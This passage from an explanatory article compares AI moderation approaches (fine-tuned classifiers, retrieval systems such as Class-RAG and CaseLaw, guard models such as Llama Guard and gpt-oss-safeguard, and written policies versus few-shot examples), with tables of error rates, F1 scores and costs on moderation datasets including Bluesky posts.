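A lopsided training set can also harm a classifier in ways that changing the threshold can't fix, because the classifier has few violations to learn from. Bates and Gurevych (2023) gave early evidence of this in *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, where they trained several classifiers on 100 to 1,000 texts with four class balances, from "extreme" to "balanced", and kept the test sets the same. They measured average precision, which averages precision over the possible thresholds and so depends only on how well a model ranks the texts.

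The table gives the results of fully fine-tuning RoBERTa, a small language model, on two tasks. One was to find insincere questions on the website Quora. The other, which isn't moderation, was to find product reviews that describe something that didn't happen.

| Training data | Insincere questions | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100 texts, extreme | 19.9 | 21.8 |
| 1,000 texts, extreme | 42.0 | 72.3 |
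| 100 texts, balanced | 47.1 | 73.6 |
| 1,000 texts, balanced | 55.7 | 82.4 |

On both tasks, training on 100 balanced texts worked better than training on 1,000 extremely unbalanced ones. An operator with a limited labelling budget should therefore look for extra violations to train on, then raise the threshold to reflect how rare violations are on the platform.

Bates and Gurevych also proposed LaGoNN, which combines fine-tuning with retrieval. It finds the training text most similar to the one being classified and appends that text's label and distance to the input. With an extremely unbalanced set of 100 training texts, this raised a tuned classifier's average precision on insincere questions from 24.1 to 30.7. With a balanced set of 100, it made almost no difference (43.5 and 42.8). The retrieved label seems to help most when the training data contains few violations.

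### When the rules change

Class-RAG, a system that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, combines the two ideas on a larger scale. It fine-tunes a language model to judge posts using similar safe and unsafe examples from a library. Operators can edit the library to correct mistakes quickly, without retraining the model.

Lu and colleagues tested Class-RAG and other systems on their posts about conflict between men and women, before and after a policy change that relabeled a fifth of the posts. The first two columns of figures show the share of safe posts that each system placed in one of the three risk levels. The last two show the share of risky posts that it passed as safe, estimated from the published scores assuming the four levels were equally common.

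| System | Safe posts flagged: before | after | Risky posts passed: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy, no examples | 45.5% | 44.7% | 14% | 14% |
| Retrieved examples, old library | 27.8% | 37.9% | 10% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned model | 15.0% | 32.5% | 8% | 11% |
| Class-RAG | 14.7% | 30.7% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama Guard | 34.3% | 40.5% | 11% | 13% |
| CaseLaw | 11.7% | 12.0% | 5% | 4% |

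Before the rules changed, the fine-tuned model produced far fewer false positives and false negatives than the same base model with a written policy or retrieved examples. After the change, the tuned model's false-positive rate more than doubled and its average recall fell from 77% to 66%. That is roughly the drop in recall one would expect if the model kept applying the old rules, since it would then get most of the relabelled posts wrong.

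The performance of CaseLaw, the voting system that Lu and colleagues developed, hardly declined, but they had relabeled the affected cases in its library, about 8,000 of 40,000 if the changes were spread evenly. Adapting the system therefore required new labels but no training, and the comparison doesn't show how well a model retrained on those labels would have done. Class-RAG's decline is more surprising because it also has an editable library. If that library was updated too, its tuned model must have kept much of the old policy in its weights.

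### Guard models on ordinary posts

Guard models are already fine-tuned, so an operator doesn't need examples or training data. Majumdar and colleagues tested two of them on Bluesky posts. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and a fixed set of safety categories. Shieldstral, released in 2026, accepts a policy at the time of use. The table compares each with the general-purpose model it was built from. The false-positive rates are approximate, and the 1,000 random posts contained only 27 violations.

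| Model and rules | False positives, random posts | Violations missed | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 11% | 58% | 0.14 | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 6% | 50% | 0.24 | 4% |
| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 5% | 17% | 0.44 | 2% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 33% | 4% | 0.13 | 7% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 8% | 12% | 0.35 | 2% |

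Llama Guard made more false alarms and more misses than Llama 4, so a different trade-off between the two can't explain its lower F1. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's policy reduced both kinds of error but closed less than half of the F1 gap.

Shieldstral's result depends partly on the threshold. It missed fewer violations than Mistral but flagged 34% of all random posts, and only 7% of those flags were correct. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten separate questions about each post, each with a threshold of 0.5. If one "yes" was enough to flag a post and the errors were independent, a false-positive rate of just under 4% per question would give an overall rate of 33%. A higher threshold might have prevented many of these flags.

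Defenders of guard models can reply that companies built them to check conversations with chatbots, not to enforce a social network's rules on rudeness. Lu and colleagues' results support this. Llama Guard's average recall was 59% on the posts about men and women, where they had to translate its categories into four risk levels, compared with 77% for their fine-tuned model. On CoPro, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites of them, Llama Guard reached 84% and the fine-tuned model 82%. An operator who screens requests to a chatbot may do well with a guard model that would be a poor choice for a forum.

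### Guard models that read the rules

Developers have since tried to train guard models to apply whatever policy they receive. Older models can't easily do this. Llama Guard, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), has 14 fixed categories, and an operator can exempt some of them, but changing their structure requires retraining. Supplying a policy as context may not help either, since Qwen3Guard keeps its fixed categories when given one, according to *AdaGuard* (2026).

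The newer approach trains a model on the same kinds of content under different policies. A sexual image, for example, violates a strict policy but is acceptable under one that allows such images. The model can't learn a fixed label for the image, so it has to use the policy. This also makes its verdicts depend less on the training mix, although it could still learn that most policies forbid most of the content it is given.

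*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) reports that this kind of training raised the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on images from 20.6 to 76.9. F1 alone doesn't show how the false-positive rate changed.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which reason about a written policy before giving a verdict, also improved on the general models they came from. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for its base model and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. Because one wrong verdict makes the whole answer wrong, a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would score about the same as the safeguard model. On two test sets that required only one verdict per item, the safeguard model's F1 was only about 2.5 points higher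 than the base model's.

So further safety training doesn't always make a model worse at moderation, despite what the Llama Guard result might suggest. Training on many policies seems to preserve the flexibility that a model can lose when it is trained on one set of categories. But OpenAI tested text under its own policies and published no false-positive rates, so its results can't be compared directly with those from Bluesky.

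In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading models. It recommends these models for new or changing harms, subtle questions and cases where labels are scarce.

### Written rules instead of examples

A general model's prompt can also include a written policy. Majumdar and colleagues tried prompts with four levels of detail. The shortest, at 242 words, only defined Bluesky's labels. The other three added the reasons for the rules, instructions about what each label covers and excludes, or both. The complete policy had 3,014 words.

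The models flagged the most posts when they had only the definitions. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Exceptions seem especially useful because they specify which posts not to flag, as safe examples do in a few-shot prompt.

The next table compares the complete policy against prototypical examples, which worked best of the three ways of choosing examples on these posts. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 on the random posts.

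| Model | Complete policy | Prototypical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55, 0.67, 0.60 | 0.53, 0.67, 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42, 0.67, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.92, 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31, 0.58, 0.41 | 0.27, 0.88, 0.42 |

For Gemini, the two methods are practically equivalent. GPT-5.6's F1 scores are also similar, but the share of violations it missed fell from 42% to 12%. Gemma's fell from 33% to 8%, while its false-positive rate rose from between 2% and 3% to about 5%. GPT-5.6 and Gemma were both more inclined to flag content when they had examples, as one would expect from prompts with far more violating examples than safe ones. The sample contained few violations, so the size of the change is uncertain.

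Written rules did not work as well in every test. In the test by Lu and colleagues, a Qwen model given only the policy wrongly flagged nearly half of the safe posts. Those posts often depended on sarcasm and implied hostility, and the model had to choose among four levels. Examples may be more useful when the boundary is hard to put into words.

Models can also interpret the same policy differently. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models for supporting passages, Gemma cited only about half of the policy's 177 rules. It often labelled crude posts "rude" where Qwen cited an exception and called them safe. Human annotators agreed on which decision was better in only 40% of these cases, so some of the decisions counted as errors reflect disagreement about the rule itself.

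### Does the order of the rules matter?

Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, compare a policy to a stack of sieves, in which a post that fits an early category tends not to reach the later ones. They advise operators to put the most common category first, which often means describing permitted content before prohibited content. Moving a category up makes the model more likely to choose it, so they suggest doing this when missing that category would be especially harmful. They also recommend listing what a category excludes before what it includes.

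Their advice comes from experiments and from running safety teams at OpenAI and Facebook, but they give no error rates. If they are right, the order of rules is another hidden way of setting the operating point. Unlike recency bias, this effect favours whatever comes first. A simple test would be to keep the policy's wording, reverse the order of its sections and count both kinds of error.

Software can avoid the effect by checking the rules separately. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that reads the post once and then checks many rules in parallel, each without reference to the others, so their order can't influence the verdicts. But every additional check gives a safe post another chance of being flagged, as with Shieldstral's ten questions, so the operator may have to require stronger evidence of a violation in each check. *LPG* (2026) describes a model that instead works out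 what the user wants, then picks the relevant rules and has to name the ones violated.

Many written policies also contain examples, which can bring back the original problem. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend showing both content that belongs to a category and similar content that doesn't. A tutorial on OpenAI's GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard suggests including boundary examples with both labels in a policy of 400 to 600 tokens. OpenAI released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, the *Teen Safety Policy Pack*, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The pack's instructions describe the examples in a policy as part of the framework for decisions.

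A policy that gives six forbidden posts and one permitted post as examples is still an unbalanced few-shot prompt. The surrounding rules may reduce the skew, but no published study seems to have varied the balance or order of the examples inside a policy for gpt-oss-safeguard. In the German experiment, at least, six detailed legal questions in the prompt did not prevent the skew.

### Cost and speed

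Written rules are usually faster and cheaper to use than examples, especially for posts with images. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma processed about 61 posts a minute with only the label definitions and 49 with the complete policy. Prototypical examples made it about 6.5 times slower than detailed rules. Judging all 4,000 posts with Gemini cost $26 to $49 with written instructions, depending on the length of the instructions, and $113 with prototypical examples.

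Fine-tuning reduces the computation needed for each post but takes more preparation. Two hundred examples of 50 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to every call, or 10 billion tokens a day on a platform that checks a million posts a day. A fine-tuned model doesn't need these examples in its prompt, but the operator has to collect labels, train the model and repeat the work when the rules change.

Models that reason about a policy can also require a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. To reduce this, the company first runs small, fast classifiers that catch nearly everything relevant, then sends only the flagged content to the reasoning model. Suppose the first classifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 20% of safe posts, and the second catches 90% of the violations it receives and wrongly flags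 5% of the safe posts. If their errors are independent, together they catch 88% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe posts. The second model processes only about a fifth of the posts, but it can't catch violations that the first one missed.

Some newer guards make a similar choice within one model. SingGuard has a mode that gives a quick verdict on easy posts and reasons only about difficult ones. AdaGuard (2026) decides for each rule whether to reason. PolicyShiftGuard doesn't reason at all and usually answers within five tokens, and the first token is enough when the operator needs only a yes or no.
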